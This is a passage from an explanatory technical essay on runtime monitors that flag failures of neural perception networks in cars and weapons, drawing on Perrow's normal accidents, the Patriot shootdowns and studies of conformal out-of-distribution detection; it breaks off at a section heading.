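# Automated runtime monitors as a substitute for human diagnosis of perception failures

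## Why operators cannot diagnose a failing perception network, and what a monitor is meant to do

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into an estimate of the world. It takes a camera image or a radar return and outputs a label such as "pedestrian", a position, or the distance to an obstacle. Cars, drones and some weapons use these estimates to steer or aim. A perception failure is an output wrong enough to matter for safety, such as an estimate of 60 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away. A runtime monitor is a second component that checks the network during operation and raises a signal when the output should not be relied on.

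Engineers build monitors because the operator (the driver, pilot, or weapon crew) often cannot tell in time that the network has gone wrong, let alone why. The sociologist Charles Perrow described much the same problem in nuclear and chemical plants in the early 1980s, and his terms are still the best ones for describing it.

### How a network fails without showing it

Engineers train a perception network to recognise pedestrians from labelled examples instead of writing rules for it. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels. The result is a very long calculation from pixel values to an answer. Training constrains that calculation on the examples and, with luck, on very similar inputs. When the input is different, such as a low sun on a wet road or a trailer lying on its side, the network still returns an answer, but nothing in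 its training ensures that the answer is right.

The percentage that often accompanies a network's answer is less useful to an operator than it appears. Most classifiers produce one raw score per class and convert the scores to percentages with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score for class i and pᵢ is its share. The shares always add up to 100 percent over the classes that the engineers chose in advance. A network with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian must therefore divide 100 percent among those three even when the object is a fallen tree. The shares also depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class 67 percent, while scores of 10, 5 and 0 give it 99 percent. Training on ordinary images doesn't directly limit the gaps that strange images produce, so a network can assign a high percentage to a wrong answer, which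 people call being "confidently wrong". Many networks that estimate distance return a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

Finding the cause is harder still. A network's wrong answer comes from a great many weights acting together on all the pixels, and usually no single weight stands for "glare" or "pedestrian". An engineer therefore usually cannot trace the error to one rule, as a programmer can in conventional software. Researchers can sometimes work out what happened if they have the recorded data, enough hours, and tools such as heat maps of the pixels that most influenced an output. The operator has only the output, perhaps a confidence percentage, and the view through the windscreen. Someone operating a radar, or a drone beyond the horizon, does not have that view.

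### What Perrow meant

Perrow based the theory on the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and first set it out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, a 1981 article in the journal *Society*. The article treats as one two properties of dangerous systems that Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) separates.

Interactive complexity is the tendency of failures in different parts to combine in ways that designers did not plan for and operators do not expect. It increases when parts are close together, share a supply or feed back on one another, and when people must infer the system's state from indirect measurements. Tight coupling means processes run fast, cannot be delayed and have little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it.

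Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately, as Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) illustrates. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it gives way, people understand what is happening but may still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Odd interactions happen constantly, but there is time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such a system, small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards, which themselves add to the complexity. He calls these accidents "normal" because he considers them inevitable, even though they are rare.

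Far more often, one component breaks and the damage follows an easily traced path. A network mistaking a shadow for a wall is, by itself, an ordinary component failure. It becomes the kind of problem Perrow describes once the wrong output has passed into a route planner, a brake controller and a display, and the operator sees only their combined result.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve in the cooling system opened as it should but then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. The control-room light indicated that the valve had closed, but the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in 1979 that the light showed only that a closing signal had been sent. Readings from the drain pipe could have revealed the problem, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, which made them unreliable. No instrument directly measured the water level in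 the reactor core. The operators had two conflicting pressure readings, low in the core but high and rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure.

The operators had been trained to fear letting the pressurizer fill completely with water, which can damage the plant. So when the emergency pumps started automatically, the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100, by the commission's figures (Perrow puts the cut at about half). That left much of the core uncovered, and more than half of it melted. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, the operators had no way to pick out the important ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. When the instruments registered a sharp spike in reactor pressure, the operators blamed a faulty instrument, which was a reasonable guess because instruments were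 failing.

How much the operators were to blame is disputed. The commission held that the core would not have been damaged if they had left the pumps alone, and it criticised both their actions and their training. Perrow argues that the cut became an "error" only after investigators had worked out what was wrong, and that some of the manufacturer's own experts had shared the operators' fear of overfilling. A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gives his argument some support. The same type of valve stuck open there, and the operators made the same cut. But the reactor was running at 9 percent power, which gave them more time to recover, and they found the leak and shut it off after about 20 minutes, before it did any harm.

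Operator incomprehension, in the narrow sense used here, means lacking a correct account of which part has failed and how that failure produces the readings on display, while action could still change the outcome. It can affect an operator who knows the machine well and is paying full attention. The time limit is essential to the definition, since Perrow describes the interactions as incomprehensible "for some critical period of time", and investigators generally do understand them later. Perrow gives two reasons for the incomprehension. Sometimes the operator cannot see the interaction, as with the stuck valve, and sometimes the operator sees a sign of it but does not believe it, as with the pressure spike. In both cases, the operator forms a plausible but wrong picture of what is happening and acts on it.

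The operator therefore has to understand a failure in the time available. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage an autonomous system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs between the start of a failure and the operator's correction. Part of that delay is the time the operator takes to realize that something is wrong.

### One minute in Kuwait

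Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds, tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles and can fire with little human involvement. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by an Army psychologist who studied both incidents. The friendly aircraft were shot down even though Patriot's crews had one advantage over the operator of a neural network, which was that Patriot sorted its targets by programmed criteria that investigators could later examine and criticise.

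The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the board of inquiry's findings. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them on their display. The computer had assigned that symbol because the Tornado's flight path fitted its criteria, which were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The aircraft had also failed to answer the electronic query used to tell friend from foe. With about one minute to respond, the crew fired, within their rules of engagement, and both men in the Tornado died.

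There was a good deal the battery's crew could not know. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that its own crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and had no wide view of the traffic overhead. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed, but the crew could not know that waiting would have helped. Army tests had exposed this weakness in classification years earlier, but Hawley found that the results never reached operator training, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system.

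A different chain of events led to the shootdown of the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers to stay on standby so that a person could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), radar interference then produced the track of a nonexistent ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires on its own. The interceptor searched for its target with its own seeker and found the jet. Hawley calls both shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The label fits the second especially well, since a safety precaution and a mode setting combined to cause a launch that nobody had intended.

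The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that the data were often insufficient to determine exact causes. It also pointed out that there were about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so much friendly traffic, even very rare misclassifications will eventually involve a friendly aircraft. Any monitor that looks for rare failures among mostly correct outputs has the same problem.

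### The four tasks

Dealing with a perception failure takes four steps. A person or machine must detect that the output is wrong, diagnose which part failed and why, decide on a response, and act on it in time. The Tornado's attackers had a minute and no sign that the symbol they saw was mistaken, so they skipped detection and diagnosis and went straight to deciding on a response.

"Runtime monitor" is a loose name for several devices, and they take over different parts of this work.

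| Kind of monitor | Detect | Diagnose | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Indirectly: flags inputs unlike the training data | No | No | No |
| Failure predictor | Yes: estimates whether this particular output is wrong | No | No | No |
| Fault locator | Usually | Yes, among faults its designers listed | No | No |
| Run-time assurance | Only that the vehicle is nearing a safety limit | No | Yes, by a rule set in advance | Yes, by overriding or replacing the controller |

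The "assurance monitors" of Assured Autonomy, a program of the US defence research agency DARPA, mostly perform the functions in the top two rows, but they report a degree of trust instead of a simple alarm. Any detector can raise a false alarm when the output is right or miss a failure when the output is wrong. A monitor also reports only on the quantity it measures. The valve light at Three Mile Island, a kind of monitor, showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's actual position.

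Only one row of the table includes diagnosis. Whether this is a serious gap depends on what has to happen after the alarm. The Tornado had a warning for failed identification equipment, but certain power failures did not set it off. To use the procedures for getting home without identification, the crew needed to know that the equipment was dead, but not why. Detection alone might have saved them, although the board also found the instructions for that situation misleading. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended a modification so that the warning would come on in every failure mode.

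Three Mile Island had many alarms, but they did not help because the right response depended on the fault. Operators needed to add water if there was a leak, but reduce it if the pressurizer was overfull. After the accident, the manufacturer sent out new instructions that favored keeping the pumps on. Perrow reports that these proved dangerous at another plant several months later.

A delivery robot that can safely stop whatever the camera fault is like the Tornado case. A car in fast traffic, where braking hard may be as dangerous as carrying on, is closer to the reactor case. For both, engineers must decide in advance what the monitor measures, how bad a reading must be to raise an alarm, and which fallback action should follow: stopping, slowing, holding fire or handing over to a person. They have months to decide, rather than the operator's one minute, but they can't observe the actual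 failure. Does giving the four tasks to a machine remove the need to understand the failure, or only move it elsewhere?

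## How a detector decides that an input is unfamiliar

An unfamiliar-input detector compares each new image with the perception network's training images and raises an alarm when the difference is large. Engineers call such an image out-of-distribution. Networks tend to make more mistakes on these images, so the detector treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign, without checking whether the network is wrong about the particular image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats that check separately, as out-of-model-scope monitoring.

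*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector that scores how strange each camera frame is, converts the score to a p-value, combines several p-values into a number called a martingale, and raises an alarm when that number stays too high. Newer detectors have surpassed it, but many still follow the same steps.

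### Scoring a single frame

In the main test, a simulated car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A perception network estimates the distance from camera images 20 times a second, and a controller uses the distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The detector runs at the same time on the same images.

At its core is another neural network, which Cai and Koutsoukos trained on the same 8,160 images as the perception network. They built two versions. One is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from the list. Training makes it good at rebuilding the kind of image in the training set, and usually worse at rebuilding anything else. The strangeness score, or nonconformity score, is the squared difference between the original image z and the rebuilt image z′,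 added up over all the pixels:

s = ‖z − z′‖²

Their autoencoder is variational, which means its encoder produces a range of possible lists instead of a single one. The autoencoder can therefore rebuild the same frame several times with small random differences.

The other version, deep support vector data description (SVDD), rebuilds nothing. Its network φ maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points for all the training images as close as possible to a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance from that centre:

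s = ‖φ(z) − c‖²

A frame can get a high score for reasons unrelated to braking. In one normal run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign poorly, so the frames scored high until the car had passed it. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a set of slides on the same method, Koutsoukos proposes multiplying the error at each pixel by that pixel's influence on the perception network's output. A badly rebuilt sign would then add little to the score if it hardly affected the distance estimate.

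### Turning the score into a p-value

A raw score means little without something to compare it with. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore collected 2,040 more images under the training conditions, kept them out of training, and scored each one. This is the calibration set. The p-value of a new frame is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

p = (number of calibration images with a score of s or more) / (number of calibration images)

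If 1,020 of the 2,040 score at least as high as the new frame, p is 0.5 and the frame is ordinary. If only 20 do, p is about 0.01.

The formula gives a p-value of exactly zero to a frame stranger than every calibration image, and the next step would then divide by zero. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later detector for video and other time series, adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. With 2,040 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/2,041.

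The simplest detector would raise an alarm whenever p fell below 0.01. For frames like those in the calibration set, this would happen about 1 percent of the time. At 20 frames a second, that is a false alarm every five seconds on average, which drivers would not tolerate.

### Combining the p-values

In normal driving, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so low ones appear occasionally. In unfamiliar conditions, they should be low repeatedly. The martingale measures how much evidence of unfamiliar conditions has built up. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the idea as a gambler betting against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

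The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next p-value will be low. Each p-value multiplies the gambler's wealth by ε·p^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how aggressive the bet is. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.5 cuts it to 0.71. If p-values are evenly spread, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect a profit. Since nobody can tell in advance which ε will work best, Cai and Koutsoukos average over all of them. For N p-values, the result is

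M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ₌₁ᴺ ε·pₖ^(ε−1) dε

Suppose N is 10. If all ten p-values are 0.5, M is about 0.2, so the gambler has lost four-fifths of the money. Changing one of them to 0.01 raises M to only about 0.4, so a single odd frame has little effect on M. If all ten are 0.1, M is about 38, and if all ten are 0.01, it is about 1.8 × 10⁸.

M grows so fast that Cai and Koutsoukos use its natural logarithm, which is about 19 in the last case. For the SVDD version with ten p-values, they tried alarm thresholds of 12 and 14 on the logarithm. The logarithm reaches 14 when all ten p-values are about 0.02, which means each frame is stranger than 98 percent of the calibration set.

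The SVDD version takes its ten p-values from the ten latest frames, which cover half a second. The autoencoder version rebuilds the current frame ten times and gets a p-value from each attempt. It then adds up the evidence over time with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Mₜ₋₁ − δ), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds τ

In one setting, δ = 6 and τ = 156. A frame with ln M of 19 then adds 19 − 6 = 13 to the total, so it takes 13 such frames, or 0.65 seconds, for the total to pass 156 and set off the alarm. Ordinary frames lower the total towards zero.

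Cai and Koutsoukos treat the ten rebuilt images as independent evidence, which is doubtful because they all come from the same frame. If the images differ only slightly, an ordinary frame that happens to be among the strangest 1 percent will produce ten p-values near 0.01. That would almost never happen with independent evidence, but here it could happen every few seconds. Subtracting δ each time probably prevents constant false alarms, and Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ by trial.

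### The braking test

The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network and the detectors on rain between 0 and 20. They then ran 200 episodes, and in 92 of them the rain rose above 20 during the approach. The simulated rain changes only the image and not the tyres' grip, so any extra danger comes from the perception network.

On test images from the training conditions, the network's distance estimate was off by 0.56 metres on average. In the heavy-rain episode that Cai and Koutsoukos plot, the error grew to almost 11 metres. The controller was supposed to stop the car 1 to 3 metres short of the obstacle, but it crashed.

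Both versions of the detector raised an alarm in all 92 heavy-rain episodes, under each of the 12 settings that Cai and Koutsoukos report. They raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal episodes. The table gives eight of the settings.

| Version | p-values combined | Alarm threshold | False alarms in 108 normal episodes | Average delay | Distance covered at 27 m/s | Computing time per frame |
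|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | S > 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) | 27 m | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | S > 156 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) | 25 m | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | S > 240 | 0 | 18.5 frames (0.92 s) | 25 m | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | ln M > 9 | 1 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) | 28 m | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | ln M > 12 | 1 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) | 19 m | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | ln M > 14 | 0 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) | 24 m | 2 ms |
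| SVDD | 20 | ln M > 16 | 1 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) | 16 m | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | ln M > 17 | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) | 18 m | 2 ms |

The delay is the time between the rain level passing 20 and the alarm. It ranges from 12 to 21 frames, in which a car moving at 27 metres a second (97 km/h) covers 16 to 28 metres. The real distance would usually be shorter, since the car is normally braking by then. The detector was reacting to fairly modest changes in the rain level, which rose by at most 0.5 per frame and so was no higher than 30 after 20 more frames.

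The evidence on false alarms is limited. Cai and Koutsoukos report none in 108 normal episodes, but the normal approach they plot lasts only seven seconds. If the others are similar, the episodes add up to about 13 minutes of driving. Having no false alarms in that time is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 14 an hour. They also searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay under 25 frames, and they don't describe a separate set of episodes for the final test.

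Rebuilding each frame 20 times takes about 75 milliseconds, but a new frame arrives every 50, so the detector can't keep up at this setting. Cai and Koutsoukos write that their computing times are well below the time between frames, which is wrong in this case. Dropping the setting would lose little, because ten rebuilt images gave almost the same detection delay as 20. On these numbers SVDD is the better design, because it takes about 2 milliseconds and, with a 20-frame window, was also the quickest to raise an alarm.

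Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detector with a network that steers directly from camera images, without a separate distance estimate. In this test, an attacker paints two black lines on the road at a right-hand corner to make the car steer wrongly. They simulated 105 episodes with the lines in different positions. The detector raised an alarm in all 105, and the car crashed in 69. In the other 36, the alarm was correct in that the road looked unfamiliar, but there was no crash to prevent. Cai and Koutsoukos leave distinguishing the two cases to future research. They don't report how often the detector raised false alarms at unpainted corners, and they point out that an attacker might design lines that fool the detector as well.

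### What the guarantee covers

Methods built on this kind of p-value are called conformal detection, and they come with a mathematical guarantee about false alarms. If the new frames and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the chance that a frame's p-value is 0.01 or lower is at most 1 percent, whatever score the engineers chose. Strictly, this requires the version of the formula with the added one.

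A similar rule, Ville's inequality, applies to the martingale. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches c times the starting amount is at most 1/c. An alarm threshold of 20 times the starting amount would therefore keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, however long the monitor runs, as long as the monitor never resets the gambler's wealth.

None of this limits missed failures. A program that ignored the camera and picked its p-values at random would satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

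In *CODiT*, Kaur and colleagues retested the autoencoder detector. They trained it on simulated drives in clear weather, then used image-editing software to add rain, fog, snow or darkness to other drives. They measured how well it separated normal from altered clips using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar clip gets a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The detector scored 54 percent for rain, 52 for fog, 53 for snow and 51 for night. With the threshold set so that 90 percent of normal clips passed, it flagged none of the rain or snow clips and only about 2 percent of the fog and night clips. Its average false-alarm rate still stayed well below the limit.

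Kaur and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, and they may not have tuned the older one as carefully as its inventors would have. Their edited rain also looks different from the simulator's. Still, the older detector caught all 92 heavy-rain episodes in one test and did barely better than guessing in another, a difference that could not have been predicted from its guarantee.

The autoencoder detector also did poorly when a stuck camera kept sending the same picture, which makes sense because a frozen picture of a clear road is still a picture of a clear road. CODiT takes 16 frames at a time, changes their order or speed, and uses a network to predict which change it made. Shuffling a frozen clip changes nothing, so the network can't predict the change reliably, and its errors raise the strangeness score. CODiT scored between 97 and 99.7 percent on the four kinds of weather and darkness,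 but it needs about 3 milliseconds for each p-value. The weather test used 20 p-values per clip, which takes around 60 milliseconds in total.

Exchangeability is also a problem because successive video frames are nearly identical, so a real drive is easy to tell from the same frames in random order. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this and note that a martingale computed over successive frames would keep growing even in normal conditions. They therefore use a short sliding window with SVDD and assume that frames within it differ mainly by random noise.

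The results suggest that the assumption of exchangeable frames fails. If it held, with a 20-frame window and a threshold of 16 on the logarithm, any given window would exceed the threshold at most about once in nine million times. Yet one of the 108 normal episodes, which together contain roughly 15,000 windows, had a false alarm. The thresholds worked reasonably well in the simulator, but they were tuned by experiment and lack mathematical justification.

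Using the same calibration set for every frame weakens the guarantee further. If the 2,040 calibration images happen to be slightly more ordinary than normal driving, every later frame will look slightly strange, and these small differences can add up to a false alarm even though nothing has changed. Kaur and colleagues note that the guarantee for a sequence strictly requires a fresh calibration set for each frame, which is impractical in real time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also reuses one fixed set. It describes its false-alarm limit as nominal and checks it only by experiment, over the lengths of time tested.

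*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method by Shaer and colleagues to restore the guarantee for a fixed calibration set. It subtracts from the gambler's return on every bet an amount large enough to cover the likely error in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images and 95 percent confidence, the gambler profits only if the average p-value differs from the expected 0.5 by more than about 0.04. The method therefore misses very small changes, and it still assumes that the frames are independent of one another.

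### Other ways to score an image

The guarantee holds for any score, so what a detector catches depends heavily on which score it uses. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review dozens of scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

The simplest is the network's own softmax confidence, meaning its highest class percentage. A low value counts as strange, so a confidently wrong answer goes unnoticed. The energy score uses the same raw class scores but adds them up differently:

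E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same softmax percentages as 12, 11 and 10, but the energies are about −2.4 and −12.4, respectively. Familiar images tend to produce larger raw scores and therefore lower energy, so the energy score keeps useful information that softmax discards.

Other methods use the network's internal values. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal values lie from the average for a class, accounting for how much those values normally vary and which ones vary together. Activation boxes are a cruder method, in which engineers record the lowest and highest value that each artificial neuron reaches on the training images, and the detector flags any image that takes a neuron outside its range. A detector can also measure the distance to the most similar training images, but this requires storing the training data, which Cai and Koutsoukos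 rule out as infeasible in a real vehicle.

In one comparison that Hodge and colleagues cite, no score for detecting unfamiliar inputs was best across all datasets and networks, although plain softmax confidence did best overall. They also warn that although a detector built into the perception network is efficient, its performance depends closely on the network's.

Many of these scores don't apply to the braking system, because its network outputs a distance rather than classes and therefore has no softmax confidence or energy. Dario and colleagues similarly complain that researchers designed most detectors for networks that assign one label to a whole image, and very few for networks that locate objects within it.

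Koutsoukos's slides include a test on airport images from Boeing that was harder than the one with simulated rain. The training images showed aircraft and ground vehicles, and people were the unfamiliar class. A detector combining the autoencoder with SVDD reached an AUROC of about 85 percent. This means that if an image with a person is paired at random with an image without one, the detector rates the image with the person as more familiar roughly 15 percent of the time.

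### How long newer detectors take

AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm, so a detector can score well on it and still be too slow. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors for controllers that learned by trial and error. The detector with the best AUROC took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. It ranked unfamiliar moments above normal ones, but the threshold was the highest score from a set of normal runs, and most unfamiliar moments scored below it until late in the episode. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

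Any detector that runs for a long time faces a trade-off between detection delay and false alarms. One approach is to discard old evidence, as the sliding window and CUSUM do. The delay then doesn't depend on how long the car has been driving, but a false alarm is bound to happen if the car drives long enough. The alternative is to cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The detector must then spread that chance over an unlimited future, so it needs stronger evidence as time passes. Liu and colleagues prove that under such a cap, the delay must grow at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even for a detector that has exact descriptions of conditions before and after.

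Their own detector matches this limit. It divides the gambler's starting money among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each keeps their share in cash until then, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing during the quiet period. Older methods either keep betting through the quiet period and have to win back their losses before they can raise an alarm, or need hand-set thresholds to stop the betting.

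Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, using 1,000 calibration images. After 8,000 undamaged pictures, their detector needed a median of 51 damaged ones to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for the earlier method. At 20 frames a second, a car moving at 27 metres a second travels about 69 metres in 51 frames and about 330 metres in 245. The comparison with the braking test is loose, because the images and the strength of the guarantee differ, but 69 metres is much too far to travel before an alarm for a car that starts braking 100 metres from an obstacle.

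The method also becomes slow over a long drive, because its total computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of frames. One of the run lengths that Liu and colleagues timed was 12,000 frames, which is only ten minutes of video. The method seems better suited to catching a camera lens that degrades over weeks than to catching a sudden change on the road.

Some recent detectors try to avoid alarms about harmless changes. The monitor built by Prinster and colleagues reweights its calibration examples when the mix of inputs shifts slightly, and raises an alarm only if the shift is too large to correct for or the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. It needs the correct answers to do this. In one of their examples, a hospital that predicts sepsis eventually learns which patients fell ill.

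*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) tracks the errors of a network that predicts where other road users will go. It models how these errors normally vary over time, so it doesn't have to treat successive frames as unrelated, and then applies CUSUM. On three driving datasets, it cut the detection delay by 15 to 35 percent compared with the best earlier method of its kind, and the amount of computation per step stays constant. The errors can be measured because the road users' actual paths show within seconds whether the predictions were right. A camera's distance estimate can't be checked this way unless the vehicle has another way to measure the distance.

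## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong answer

An unfamiliar-input detector measures how much an image differs from the training images, not whether the network's answer is wrong. In Cai and Koutsoukos's painted-line test, some alarms came in episodes where the car got round the corner safely. A network can also be wrong about an image that closely resembles its training images, which is more dangerous because the detector raises no alarm.

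### Three boundaries

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers intend a system to work. Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image. Its domain requires clear daylight, a marked and fully visible runway, and an aircraft within a cone-shaped approach path that begins three nautical miles out. A monitor can check much of this without the image by comparing the aircraft's position and tilt with a list of limits.

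An input is out of distribution, as the previous section explained, when it is unlike the training data.

An input is out of model scope when this particular network gets it wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A second network trained on the same images would make different mistakes and so have a different scope. Engineers can measure scope on a test set with known answers, but not in operation, where the correct answers aren't known.

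The three boundaries overlap only partly. Training data should ideally lie inside the operational design domain, but Dario and colleagues found that 36 percent of the 12,212 training images in a public collection of runway images were outside the approach path. They removed those images before training. If they had trained a network on the whole collection, many views from outside its domain would have resembled its training data.

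A network can also be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and made the photographs steadily brighter. The network was right on 93.7 percent of the originals, and on 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent at the next three brightness levels. It isn't obvious at which level the photographs become unfamiliar. A detector that rejected everything at the first of these levels would discard about four right answers for every wrong one. A detector that accepted all the originals would let through the 6.3 percent that the network got wrong.

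### What a perfect detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues then asked how much protection a flawless unfamiliar-input detector would give. They could test this without building one, because experimenters who mix familiar and unfamiliar images themselves know which is which. They can reject every unfamiliar image, accept every familiar one, and count the network's errors in each group.

The experiments used three collections of small photographs as familiar data and paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes of object, three contained the familiar photographs made brighter, blurrier or coarser, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network. This gave 27 datasets, and using each with two network designs gave 54 scenarios.

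With new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93 percent of the network's errors in the median scenario. Its alarms were always justified, because a network can't give the right label if that label isn't among its options. With altered or attacked photographs, the detector typically missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

All the missed errors were mistakes on familiar images, so the share missed depends on what proportion of the test images are familiar. Suppose a network is right on 93 percent of familiar images, and a test has 10,000 of these plus 10,000 images of new classes. The network makes 700 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, and the perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700, or 93 percent. A vehicle will rarely meet new objects that often. If only 100 of 10,000 images show something new, the same detector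 catches 100 of about 793 errors, or 13 percent.

The result also depends on how accurate the network is on familiar images. In the same one-in-a-hundred case, a network that was right on 99.9 percent of familiar images would make only about 10 errors on them, and the detector would catch 91 percent of all the network's errors. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore most useful when the network is already very reliable on familiar ones.

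Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the rankings depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or catching unfamiliar images. The activation boxes described earlier caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its published out-of-distribution scores could easily pick the wrong one for catching errors.

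They suggest an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the network gets right. One of their networks gets 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and a monitor fitted to the full set treats those 127 as examples of normal operation. Leaving such images out made the boxes tighter and raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent on average. The share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68 percent.

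Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors don't even measure unfamiliarity well. They trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between internal values separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Training hadn't required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal values for the two were nearly the same, and a better distance formula can't recover information that the network doesn't hold.

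Confidence scores have a related weakness, because a network can also be unsure how to label a familiar but ambiguous picture. Li and colleagues conclude that small changes can't fix detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Guérin and colleagues are more optimistic about the same tools, provided engineers judge them by the errors they catch.

### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error and makes the system useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures. Each situation gets a safety score S, for how far the system stays out of danger afterwards, and a mission score M, for how well it does its job. Averaged over all situations in the domain, the measures are:

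- Safety gain = S(network with monitor) − S(network alone)
- Residual hazard = S(perfect network) − S(network with monitor)
- Availability cost = M(network alone) − M(network with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger that the network posed without the monitor. The scores can account for some errors mattering more than others. For example, overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement is usually less dangerous than overlooking one in the road. The safety gain is negative if false alarms cause more danger than the monitor prevents.

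In practice, nobody can calculate every consequence of each answer, so engineers usually count every error as equally bad. Safety gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor caught an error, residual hazard is the share on which it missed one, and availability cost is the share on which it rejected a right answer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for cars.

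### Three monitors on a runway

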